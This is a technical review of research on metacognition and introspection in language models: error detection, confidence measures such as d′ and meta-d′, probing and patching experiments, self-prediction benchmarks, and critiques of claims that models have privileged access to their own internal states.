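Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, tested whether GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 become more cautious when one kind of error is costly. The models sorted sentences into two classes, for instance positive and negative, and some prompts described one of the two answers as high-risk. The measure was the decision criterion from signal detection theory, a standard way to separate a bias towards one answer from the ability to tell the classes apart:

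$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right], \qquad d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, $F$ is the share of negative sentences that it also labels positive, and $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher $c$ means the model has a stronger bias against answering "positive", while $d'$ measures how well it distinguishes positive from negative sentences. All three models shifted $c$ in the direction appropriate to the stated risk.

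A shift in $c$ doesn't by itself show that a model used its confidence. Suppose $H$ is 0.8 and $F$ is 0.2, so $c$ is 0 and $d'$ is about 1.7. A model that switches its least certain "positive" answers might end up with $H$ at 0.6 and $F$ at 0.07, which raises $c$ to 0.6 and leaves $d'$ about the same. A model that switches a quarter of its "positive" answers at random would have $H$ at 0.6 and $F$ at 0.15, which raises $c$ to 0.4 but lowers $d'$ to 1.3. Researchers need to check that the model still tells the classes apart as well as before, or that the answers it switches are the uncertain ones.

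Models that write out their reasoning can also respond to uncertainty by thinking for longer. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) compared self-rated confidence with accuracy and reasoning length. Accuracy generally rose with confidence, but reasoning length followed no consistent pattern. Anthropic's models often reasoned less on questions they rated with high confidence, while several open-weight models reasoned more. Length is an imperfect measure of caution, because some problems need many steps even when the model is likely to solve them.

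## Error detection as a test for a separate evaluating signal

*Metacognition in human decision-making* describes how people often know they have made a mistake before anyone tells them. This is harder to explain than declining a question, because a system can decline just because its candidate answer is weak. Whatever first favoured an answer presumably still favours it after the system has given it, so the system seems to need a second source of information to reject it.

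### One signal or two

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, turned this idea into a mathematical model of human confidence. Suppose the true state is either +1 or −1, such as dots moving right or left. A person receives a signal $x_{\text{act}}$, which is the true state plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The person chooses "+" if the signal is positive.

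In a first-order model, the same signal also sets the person's confidence. If both states are equally likely beforehand, the probability that "+" is right is

$$P(+ \mid x_{\text{act}}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2x_{\text{act}}}}$$

A signal of 0.5 gives a confidence of 0.73, and a signal near zero gives a confidence near 0.5. Confidence never falls below 0.5, because a signal that made "−" more likely would have led the person to choose "−". A first-order system can therefore give low confidence to its choice between two options, but it can't rate that choice as probably wrong.

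In a second-order model, confidence comes from another signal, $x_{\text{eval}}$, that is partly independent of the first. Suppose its noise is fully independent, also with a standard deviation of 1, and its value is −1.5. The evaluating part of the system also knows that "+" was the choice. That is evidence too, since a chooser with this much noise picks "+" 84% of the time when "+" is true and 16% of the time when it is false. The odds that "+" is right are

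$$e^{2x_{\text{eval}}} \times \frac{P(\text{chose}+ \mid +)}{P(\text{chose}+ \mid -)} = e^{-3} \times \frac{0.84}{0.16} \approx 0.26$$

which is a probability of about 0.21. The system concludes that it was probably wrong, although nothing new has arrived from outside.

From the evaluating signal alone, without information about the choice, the probability would be only 0.05. If the evaluator also had access to the strength of the choice signal, a weak 0.5, the probability would be 0.12. Fleming and Daw's evaluator has access to the choice but not to the strength of the choice signal, which is why they describe self-evaluation as computationally equivalent to judging another person's decision.

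With these numbers, the system would detect about 57% of its errors and wrongly reject about 3% of its correct choices. It would detect fewer errors if the evaluating signal were noisier or the two signals were more strongly correlated, and none if the signals were identical.

A system can also detect errors by gathering more evidence after it has chosen and adding it to the original signal. Fleming and Daw call this a postdecisional model. In their second-order model, unlike this one, the choice itself affects confidence. Confidence ratings made after choosing should therefore be lower on average than ratings made before, and should better separate right choices from wrong ones. Fleming and Daw cite an anagram experiment that found better separation, though the drop in confidence wasn't statistically significant. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports better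 separation in two experiments and lower confidence in one of them.

### Measuring how much confidence adds

A second signal could also show up in how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The raw separation can mislead because it depends on how well the system does the task. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, also warn that simple correlations between confidence and accuracy are sensitive to response biases.

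Psychologists often measure the ability to tell two classes apart with d′. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal first-order observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If meta-d′ divided by the actual d′ on the task is 1, the ratings reflect all the information behind the choice. A lower ratio means some of that information was lost, and a ratio above 1 suggests that confidence draws on information the choice didn't use. In Fleming and Daw's simulations, ratios above 1 appeared together with error detection.

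Servajean and Servajean measured this ratio in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence came from speech or writing. The ratios were between about 0.65 and 0.90, so the ratings showed no sign of extra information. A second signal could still exist, because noise in converting it into a five-point rating would also lower the ratio. AUROC also depends on task performance. DeepSeek's ratings had a higher AUROC on one task than Mistral's had on another, but a lower ratio, because DeepSeek's task was easier for it.

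The ratio doesn't work for open-ended questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, points out that answering a trivia question doesn't involve choosing between two classes, so researchers can't calculate the task's d′ from that choice. If they use right and wrong answers as the two classes, they calculate the ratio's numerator and denominator from the same data, which forces it close to 1.

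For such questions, researchers can instead ask the model whether its answer is correct and calculate d′ from the verdicts. They use the formula given earlier, but $H$ is now the share of right answers the model endorses and $F$ is the share of wrong answers it endorses. This d′ measures how well the verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't adjust for task performance as meta-d′ does. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) and the main experiment on error detection both use this measure.

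### Answer, verify, correct

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, researchers at Google DeepMind had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions at temperature zero and rate its confidence, without writing any reasoning. In a second prompt, they showed Gemma the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct, allowing only "Y" or "N". In a third, they also showed it this verdict and asked what it believed the correct answer was.

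Gemma's first answers were right 75.5% of the time. It endorsed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.67. Its rejections were therefore much more informative than its endorsements. Roughly 85% of the answers it rejected were wrong. An endorsement raised the chance that an answer was right only from 75.5% to about 82%.

A second-order model predicts some leniency. In the worked example, the system endorses 97% of its right choices and 43% of its wrong ones, because having made a choice is evidence that the choice is right. Gemma was more lenient than that reasoning justifies. If its evaluations of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, as d′ assumes, it would have made the fewest mistaken verdicts by endorsing about 44% of its errors.

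The d′ depends on that assumption because it is extrapolated from a single, very lenient threshold. Without the assumption, the yes-or-no verdicts separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.65.

### Verdicts that output probability doesn't predict

The researchers base their case for a second signal mainly on what predicts Gemma's verdicts. If the verdict only reflected the answer's output probability, Gemma should reject the answers to which it had assigned the lowest probability. Across all questions, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.668. Adding stated confidence raised the AUROC to 0.832.

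Looking only at wrong answers is more informative, since across all answers two measures can agree simply because both are higher when the answer is right. Among the wrong answers, output probability predicted which ones Gemma would endorse with a score of 0.481, about chance, while stated confidence scored 0.737. The average probability of the answer's tokens therefore doesn't explain why Gemma rejected some of its errors and accepted others. An appendix gives slightly different figures, 0.530 and 0.703, which support the same conclusion.

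Output probability also barely predicted Qwen 2.5 7B's verdicts on its own wrong answers, at 0.534 against 0.655 for stated confidence. Across all of Qwen's answers, however, output probability was the better predictor, at 0.750 against 0.703.

The researchers then trained probes on the hidden state at the newline after the answer, where Kumaran and colleagues had found a stored evaluation that influences stated confidence. The probes predicted Gemma's verdict with an AUROC of 0.986 across all questions and 0.958 among wrong answers. The text-only classifier described earlier reached 0.564. Output probability and stated confidence together reached 0.715 among wrong answers. Across all questions, they reached 0.908 when the regression also included whether each answer was right.

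The probe's figures are very high, but they describe how well it predicts Gemma's verdict, not correctness. Lu's work on correctness probes showed that this distinction matters. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with how strongly Gemma favoured "Y" over "N", but only at 0.46 with whether the answer was right. The more useful finding is that Gemma's verdict was largely settled before the request for it, since the newline comes before that request.

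### Restoring and removing the evaluation

The researchers ran the patching test described earlier on 1,000 questions to check whether the verdict depends on the newline's hidden state. They overwrote the answer and restored one hidden state at a time.

| Hidden state restored in Gemma | d′ |
|---|---|
| None, with the answer overwritten | 0.09 |
| Last token of the answer, layer 15 | 1.23 |
| Newline after the answer, layer 30 | 0.89 |
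| Last token of the prompt, layer 35 | 1.25 |
| Original run, with nothing overwritten | 1.17 |

Restoring the newline brought back about 74% of Gemma's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring either of two later tokens had no effect, even though probes could predict the verdict from either one.

Removing the newline's state by replacing it with an average had almost no effect at any layer, while replacing the state of the answer's last token lowered d′ to −0.21 at layer 22. At layer 27, replacing the answer token's state alone left d′ at 0.82, but replacing both states reduced it to 0.31. The newline's state can therefore support the verdict, but Gemma can reach the verdict without it as long as the answer token's state is intact. Kumaran and colleagues found, however, that removing the newline's state alone did disrupt ratings of stated confidence.

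The restored state could contain the answer itself, which the model evaluates later. Kumaran and colleagues addressed this possibility for stated confidence by swapping states between questions, but the verdict experiment doesn't include such a swap. The probe results suggest that an evaluation is present at the newline, and the patching results show that something there affects the verdict, but together they don't establish that the evaluation is what affects it.

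Qwen showed the same pattern of restored and removed states, but overwriting the answer lowered its d′ only from 1.44 to 0.83. It therefore kept more than half of its apparent ability to detect errors with no usable answer to evaluate. The researchers attribute this to the intact question. A model that says "N" to hard questions and "Y" to easy ones will reject more wrong answers than right ones without evaluating any of them. This can explain very little of Gemma's error detection, because overwriting the answer removed almost all of its d′.

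### Which corrections succeed

Gemma's second answers were right 79.2% of the time, compared with 75.5% for its first answers. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had endorsed. When it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time, whether it had rejected or endorsed the original.

The researchers argue that an evaluating process with its own access to the model's knowledge should indicate which corrections will succeed. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, its outputs did not predict which corrections succeeded. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.524, and a combination of stated confidence, output probability and the strength of the verdict had 0.475. The probe on the newline reached 0.614, which is reliably above chance but ranks a successful correction above an unsuccessful one only about 61% of the time.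 In Qwen, the probe reached 0.679 and the same combination 0.575.

Two other tests gave much higher figures, but both results have simpler explanations. When the researchers showed Gemma GPT-4o's wrong answers, probes predicted successful corrections with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86. Gemma had originally answered most of those questions correctly, so a probe could do well by detecting whether Gemma knew the subject.

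On MNLI, a task in which the model labels how two sentences are related, the probe reached 0.862. The researchers tested only "neutral" cases because Gemma rarely changed its answer on the others. MNLI has only three labels, so rejecting one leaves two. A hidden state that indicates which of the two fits could therefore predict success without containing any estimate of Gemma's ability to improve. A probe trained to predict successful corrections on trivia also did little better than chance on MNLI, and one trained on MNLI did slightly worse than chance on trivia.

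With the control for question difficulty described earlier, the probe still improved the prediction of whether the second answer would be right, raising the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.934. The high baseline suggests that this analysis included all the questions, most of which Gemma answered correctly both times. The improvement therefore gives little support to the figure of 0.614 for the corrections.

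The improvement in accuracy is also weak evidence for a second signal, because the first prompt prohibited reasoning while the second answers often included some. The researchers argue that the improvement must come from an evaluation that weighs the possible answers differently, since lucky resampling is impossible at temperature zero. But Gemma may have done better because it had more room to work out the answer, which is closer to the postdecisional model. Having Gemma answer each question again under the looser prompt, without seeing its first answer or its verdict, would show how much of the gain needs no evaluation.

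Even at temperature zero, a model may not give its most probable answer, because it picks the most probable token at each step. Suppose it gives "Boston" a probability of 0.35, "New York" 0.25 and "New Orleans" 0.20. The first token "New" then has a probability of 0.45, so the model writes "New York" even though "Boston" is more probable. It could later switch to "Boston" without a separate evaluating signal.

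### Where a first-order account is enough

In some tasks, the signal that produces the answer explains much of the later decision about that answer. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave models pictures and asked two-choice questions, such as which of two patches had the higher contrast. They measured the margin between the scores of the two answer tokens, $z_A - z_B$. At the same level of difficulty, judgements with larger margins were more often right. As the pictures became easier to judge, the margin usually grew for right judgements and shrank for wrong ones.

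A first-order model predicts this pattern. When the evidence for one side is strong, noise rarely pushes the signal across the boundary, and when it does, the signal usually lands just past it. But Fleming and Daw's simulations show that second-order models produce the same pattern in confidence ratings, so the pattern can't be used to tell the two kinds of model apart.

The researchers also let a model withhold its contrast judgement if it believed it had less than a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 87.7% of its judgements, though 92.2% were right, and 99.95% of those it kept were right. Its decisions matched a simple threshold on the margin in 91.6% of cases, but two unrelated rules that each withhold 87.7% of judgements would agree about 78% of the time by chance. The margin predicted the decisions with an AUROC of 0.840, which leaves room for another influence. The researchers say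 their results don't rule out a second evaluation.

### First-order explanations for open-ended answers

The argument that a first-order system can't detect its errors is weaker for trivia than for two-choice tasks. With two options, the chosen one has a probability of at least 0.5. With an open-ended question, the most probable answer may have a probability of only 0.3, and a system with a single signal can then correctly classify its answer as probably wrong. But if it chose its most probable answer, it can't identify an alternative to which it assigns a higher probability. The evidence against a first-order account is therefore that output probability fails to predict which of its errors Gemma rejects, rather than that Gemma rejects answers at all.

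That evidence rules out only one measure, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. This measure describes one wording of one answer. It doesn't show whether the rest of the probability went to a close rival, to many unlikely answers or to other wordings of the same answer. Gemma might reject "Sydney" when "Canberra" was a close second and accept it when no other answer was close, even if "Sydney" had the same probability both times. The control for question difficulty doesn't account for this, because it measures how often sampled answers are right, not how often they repeat the answer being evaluated. A stricter test would add this repetition rate to the predictors of Gemma's verdicts on its wrong answers.

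Gemma's reactions to other wrong answers also fit both accounts. In a version of the experiment with 1,929 questions, the prompt called every answer "the candidate's answer", so no label identified which answers were Gemma's own.

| Wrong answer shown to Gemma | Share endorsed |
|---|---|
| Its own | 59% |
| A plausible alternative | 31% |
| A clearly wrong answer on the same topic | 11% |
| An answer from an unrelated field | 2% |

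The researchers conclude that Gemma endorses so many of its own errors because they are hard to evaluate, not because it endorses every answer. That is probably right, but output probability would produce the same ranking. Gemma's own errors are the wrong answers to which it assigned the highest probability, and it would assign almost none to an answer from an unrelated field.

This version also shows that the evaluation works on answers Gemma didn't write. A probe trained on Gemma's verdicts about its own answers predicted its verdicts on clearly wrong alternatives with an AUROC of 0.84. In the main experiment too, Gemma evaluates an answer shown back to it in a new prompt. This is compatible with Fleming and Daw's model, in which judging oneself resembles judging someone else. But the evaluation may concern only how well an answer fits a question, while monitoring the process would require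 representing how the network arrived at the answer.

### A separate signal may not be an informative one

In Fleming and Daw's model, the second signal helps because it carries its own evidence about the world. A signal separate from output probability could lack such evidence. It would then sometimes conflict with the language model's answers without improving error detection.

Kumaran tested this for stated confidence in four models that answer without written reasoning. For each model and each of two sets of multiple-choice questions, he removed the part of stated confidence that output probability could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model would later stand behind its answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for predicting whether the answer was right was 0.49. The remainder therefore reflected the model's readiness to commit to an answer and added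 almost no information about whether the answer was right.

Gemma's verdicts on its trivia answers may be more informative than output probability. Gemma rejected about 9% of its answers, and roughly 85% of those were wrong. Output probability had an AUROC of 0.76 for correctness, slightly better than the 0.74 of stated confidence. If its values for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, about 65% of the least probable 9% of answers would be wrong. This comparison depends on the assumed curves, and the study doesn't report how well the verdicts predict correctness once output probability is known. That figure would show whether the verdicts help find errors that output probability misses or merely differ from it.

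## Whether a self-report uses information outsiders lack

A model's judgment of its own answer could catch errors that output probability misses, even if it uses only the question and answer, which anyone can read. The result of a test for privileged access depends heavily on which outsider researchers compare the model with and what they let that outsider see.

### Rival definitions and the temperature case

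Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. Their definition doesn't require a comparison with an outsider.

Comșa and Shanahan apply their definition of introspection to two kinds of self-report from Google's Gemini models. In the first, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which it said included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini can't read aloud, and Comșa and Shanahan attribute the description to imitation of human writers. In the second, they asked Gemini whether its sampling temperature was high or low. A model has no direct access to this setting, but a high temperature makes its text more erratic, and the model can read what it has written so far. Comșa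 and Shanahan accept a correct answer as a minimal example of introspection, because the temperature affected the text, which in turn affected the answer.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an analogy. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. If the person reads it and says they have a fever, an internal state has caused an accurate report, but anyone else in the room could have said the same. Song and colleagues therefore require a self-report to be more reliable than any process of equal or lower computational cost that is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. If $A$ is reliability and $o$ is an outside process, the condition is

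$$A_{\text{self}} > A_o \quad \text{for every } o \text{ with } \text{cost}(o) \le \text{cost}(\text{self})$$

The condition on effort is needed because no fact about hidden states is beyond the reach of every outsider. The text and the network's weights determine those states, so anyone with a copy of the network can rerun it and inspect them. Suppose a model's stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.75 and takes one extra run to produce. The report meets the condition if outsiders need to sample ten answers to do as well, but not if another model can reach 0.75 in one run by reading the same answer. It is less clear how to count the effort of training. A probe takes almost no computation to run, but someone first has to collect and grade the answers used to train it.

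To test the temperature case, Song and colleagues asked two GPT-4 models and two Gemini models to write a sentence and then judge their own temperature. They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 and asked for a factual sentence, a crazy one or just a sentence. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, a model judged its own temperature no more accurately than other models judged it from the same prompt and sentence.

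None of these judgements were better than chance, which weakens the second result. The models had no reliable knowledge of their temperature, so the result doesn't show that outsiders can match a real ability. Reports this inaccurate also wouldn't meet Comșa and Shanahan's definition. The first experiment is more informative because it shows what the reports followed instead of temperature.

### Predicting one's own output

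*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives the outsider evidence about the model instead of limiting the outsider's computation. Under its definition, a model knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model doesn't, even when the stronger model is given the first model's training data and the same question.

One experiment tested whether models' self-reports use information outsiders lack by asking models about responses they hadn't yet given. A model might see the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and have to predict the second character of its own continuation. If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The models had to answer without written reasoning. At first, they did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer.

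The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. They also did the reverse, with GPT-4o as the target. The table shows accuracy on datasets not in the training data.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
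| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data wouldn't have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

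Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. The question contains the original prompt, so the network can compute the start of the continuation in earlier layers and pick out its second character in later ones. This would explain why the predictions changed along with the behaviour, and why the models did poorly at predicting properties of longer responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. The network can't compute a whole review before writing its first word.

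If this is how it works, the comparison isn't quite fair to GPT-4o, because it has to learn what Llama would write, while Llama only has to start writing it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) points out that a model may predict itself better than another model can just because the two models differ. Testing the pair in both directions doesn't remove this problem, since each model resembles itself more than it resembles the other. A better outsider would be a model closely related to Llama, with slightly different later training. If that model predicted Llama almost as well as Llama predicts itself, Llama's advantage over GPT-4o would come from resemblance.

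Self-simulation also helps less with confidence than with spelling. A model that simulates its answer to the question about Australia's capital can predict that it would answer "Sydney", but the simulation doesn't reveal that this is wrong. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model could also simulate how probability is spread over possible answers and report it in words, such as "I'm 80% confident". The report would then be a form of output probability. A model's advantage at predicting itself also disappeared on questions closer to reliability, such as whether it would change its answer if the user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

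### Later comparisons between models

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that, without special training, models on average predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The paper's benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks. In one, a model predicts a particular word of its response, and in another it works out which of five similar questions led to a response it gave.

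This is a weaker test than Binder's, because the outsiders had no examples of the target's behaviour. The researchers also chose tasks on which different models respond differently, so a model that ignored the request to predict another model and always answered for itself would appear to have special knowledge of itself.

Naphade and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose in ethical dilemmas after reasoning about them. Its predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. They conclude that the model has access to its longer-term behaviour. But in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more widely over the dilemma, which they suggest leads to a more careful analysis. A more careful answer would probably be closer to the reasoned one even if the model had no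 information about itself.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) repeated Binder's comparison on more realistic behaviour and found that a model had no advantage in predicting its own behaviour. They showed a model one of its own responses and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change it. In one example of an edit's effect, Gemma misdescribed the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

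The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 examples to predict the effects of such edits on Qwen, then repeated the experiment with Llama as the target. On about 1,400 to 1,500 new cases per target, the other model predicted the effects as well as the target did. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either model's behaviour, did about as well as the trained models or slightly better.

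An earlier study by Li and colleagues found a self-advantage with the same pair of models on a narrower task, predicting whether removing a hint would change an answer. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. The advantage may be fragile, or it may appear only after a model has learned the target's general habits, which takes more data when the behaviour is varied. Another possible reason is that a model relying on self-simulation would have to simulate two long responses and compare them to predict the effect of an edit, which is much harder than finding the second letter of "Fuji".

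### What a reader can learn from the reasoning

Outsiders have much more information about a model when it reasons in writing. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) studied a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on 270 trivia, exam and mathematics questions. They controlled the length of its reasoning by cutting it off or by adding "Wait" to make it continue. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence was 0.56 with no reasoning and about 0.80 with a few hundred tokens of reasoning.

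On questions that only required recalling a fact, 200 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy hardly changed, so the reasoning must have helped the model judge its answers even when it didn't help find them. Some of the overall improvement could still come from the model solving more problems.

Podolak and Verma then gave DeepSeek's reasoning, without the final answer or stated confidence, to a different model, GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini listed the possible answers mentioned in the reasoning and estimated how likely DeepSeek was to choose each one. The entropy of these estimates served as a measure of uncertainty. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this measure had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's stated confidence, a negligible difference with 270 questions.

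They conclude that DeepSeek has no hidden sense of its own uncertainty to report and has to produce the evidence by writing. The first claim goes too far, because a poor report doesn't mean the hidden states contain nothing useful. Probes often find information about correctness there that stated confidence leaves out.

The two measures also correlated at only 0.57, so they often ranked the same answers differently. They could be equally accurate while using partly different information. Podolak and Verma don't report whether predictions using both DeepSeek's number and the reader's are more accurate than predictions using the reader's alone.

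The experiment's instructions told DeepSeek to reason about its confidence as well as its answer. In the sample transcript, it writes that its confidence is high several sentences before it gives the number, so the reader may already have seen a self-report in words. The experiment shows that the text contains most of the useful information by the time the model states its confidence, but it does not show whether the model drew on an internal signal to write that text.

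### Labels computed from hidden states

In another kind of experiment, researchers ask a model to report a property of its own hidden states. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted this from neurofeedback, in which people see a live measurement of their brain activity and learn to control it. The researchers choose a direction $\mathbf{w}$ in the model's hidden states and label each sentence $x$ by its position along that direction:

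$$y(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}(x) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\tau$ is the cut-off between the two groups. The model is given a list of labelled sentences and has to label a new one. Some directions came from probes that separate morally acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, and others were those along which the hidden states vary most. The models often labelled new sentences correctly, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that the models can monitor their own activations.

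A model could also do this by reading the sentences. If the sentences labelled 1 describe kind acts and those labelled 0 describe cruel ones, any reader can guess the rule. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested this explanation in two ways.

They shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. This produced a direction unrelated to morality that still gave every sentence a definite position, so a model that could observe its hidden states might have learned the labels. Accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

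The models might instead have failed because they saw too few examples. They were given at most a few hundred labelled sentences, while a hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so even an observer with full access to the hidden states might not be able to identify an arbitrary direction. Singh and colleagues reran the test on a Qwen model that can read enough examples to avoid this problem, and its accuracy was also low. A model might still be able to monitor only some directions. Ji-An and colleagues argue for something like this, comparing their results to findings that people and animals learn to control some patterns of brain activity more easily than others.

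The second control addresses the directions along which hidden states vary most. Singh and colleagues trained probes on the input embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. These probes predicted the labels at least as well as the models did from the same number of examples. So a model could do the task using only the words in the sentence, although the result doesn't show that it did.

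### Reporting which belief is stronger

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) studied a property closer to confidence. They gave models text that contradicted a fact the models had learned, such as a suggestion that the capital of France is Rome. They then measured how strongly "Paris" and "Rome" were each present while the model answered.

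The researchers patched each hidden state into an unrelated prompt that asks the model to talk about something, and checked whether the name came up. The name's score is the fraction of hidden states for which it did. For example, a 5-token response in an 80-layer network has 400 hidden states, so if "Paris" comes up for 100 of them, its score is 0.25. The researchers sorted the scores into three groups, showed the model 30 labelled examples and asked it to predict the group for new cases.

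Singh and colleagues found that the names alone predicted the groups about as well. Their probe used only the input embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and had no information about the conflicting text. The table compares its accuracy with the models'.

| Model and belief | Model's own prediction | Probe on two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, remembered fact | 0.46 | 0.50 |
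| Llama 3 70B, contradicting claim | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, remembered fact | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B, contradicting claim | 0.42 | 0.50 |

One likely reason is that models learn facts about often-mentioned places more firmly. The comparison favours the probe, which could train on up to 450 examples while the models were given 30. It still shows that the names predict much of the label, so the models' modest accuracy isn't evidence of privileged access.

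Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also inserted a hidden state representing the contradicting claim while leaving the text unchanged, and the model's reports shifted accordingly. They take this as evidence that the reports depend on the internal state. Singh and colleagues reply that the insertion would also change a prediction based only on the names. If a model predicts the group from how familiar "Rome" is, adding a vector for "Rome" would change its prediction even if the model did not monitor its beliefs.

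### Keeping the text fixed

Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models can control their activations. When they asked a model to write a sentence matching one of the labels, the probe's reading moved in the right direction. But a model can move the reading by writing about a kind act.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) had the model repeat the same neutral sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score and had to try to raise it without knowing what it measured. In one condition, the score rose with a probe's reading of, for example, positive sentiment. In another, it rose as the reading fell, and in a third it was random. Because the sentence stayed the same, the model could raise its score only by processing the sentence differently.

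In the main sentiment test, the probe's reading drifted upwards in all three conditions, including the one with random scores. Without the random condition, this drift could have been mistaken for control. Across four open models and three datasets, some differences between conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent. The study therefore provides no reliable evidence of control.

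The task is difficult even for a system with privileged access, because it must find one direction among thousands from 50 scores. It also tests whether a model can change its hidden states, which is a different ability from reporting them. A model could report its uncertainty accurately without being able to change it.

In a follow-up study, *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026), the sentences vary, but a different model writes them, so the model under test can't raise its score by choosing sentences to suit its own activations. The other model might still learn from earlier scores which sentences do well, so the study needs a separate check for that.

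### Reporting randomly assigned preferences

The best-controlled positive result comes from Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each with preferences about one kind of thing, such as flats or refrigerators. Every option had five attributes $x_1,\dots,x_5$, and the better option was the one with the higher total

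$$U = \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k x_k$$

The researchers drew the weights $w_k$ at random between −100 and 100. The training data contained choices based on these weights but never the weights themselves. In new conversations, the researchers asked the models how much each attribute mattered. The correlation between these reports and the weights that governed the models' choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

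The models couldn't have relied on common sense, because the weights were random. Before fine-tuning, the models' guesses correlated with the weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The fine-tuned models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their choices, because those were in separate conversations. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for new kinds of choice. It also improved reports about preferences the models had before any of this training.

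Whether this counts as privileged access depends on the definition. The result doesn't meet Binder's, because a stronger model could work out the weights from the training choices. It more plausibly meets Song's, because asking the model for the weights takes one question, while an outsider without the training data would have to watch it make many choices to infer them.

Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have stored facts about their preferences during training and retrieved them later, without observing how they make a decision. A stored fact could support some kinds of confidence report. For example, a stored fact that a model is bad at three-digit multiplication might lead it to lower its confidence on all such problems, but wouldn't help it tell which of two multiplications it had got wrong.

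### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A test of stated confidence should give the outsider everything the model can read, including the question, the answer and any written reasoning. Without the reasoning, the outsider may do worse only because it hasn't seen the model switch between two answers. The outsider also needs the same evidence about the model's past performance. If the model has trained on 10,000 of its own graded answers, the outsider should train on the same 10,000.

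The model and the outsider should also get the same amount of computation. If the outsider can write 500 tokens of analysis before giving a number, the model should too. Their general ability should also match, since a stronger outsider may spot errors by knowing the right answer, but this is harder to arrange. The best outsider is a closely related model, ideally used alongside an unrelated model of similar ability. An exact copy of the model is unsuitable because it would have the same hidden states when given the same text.

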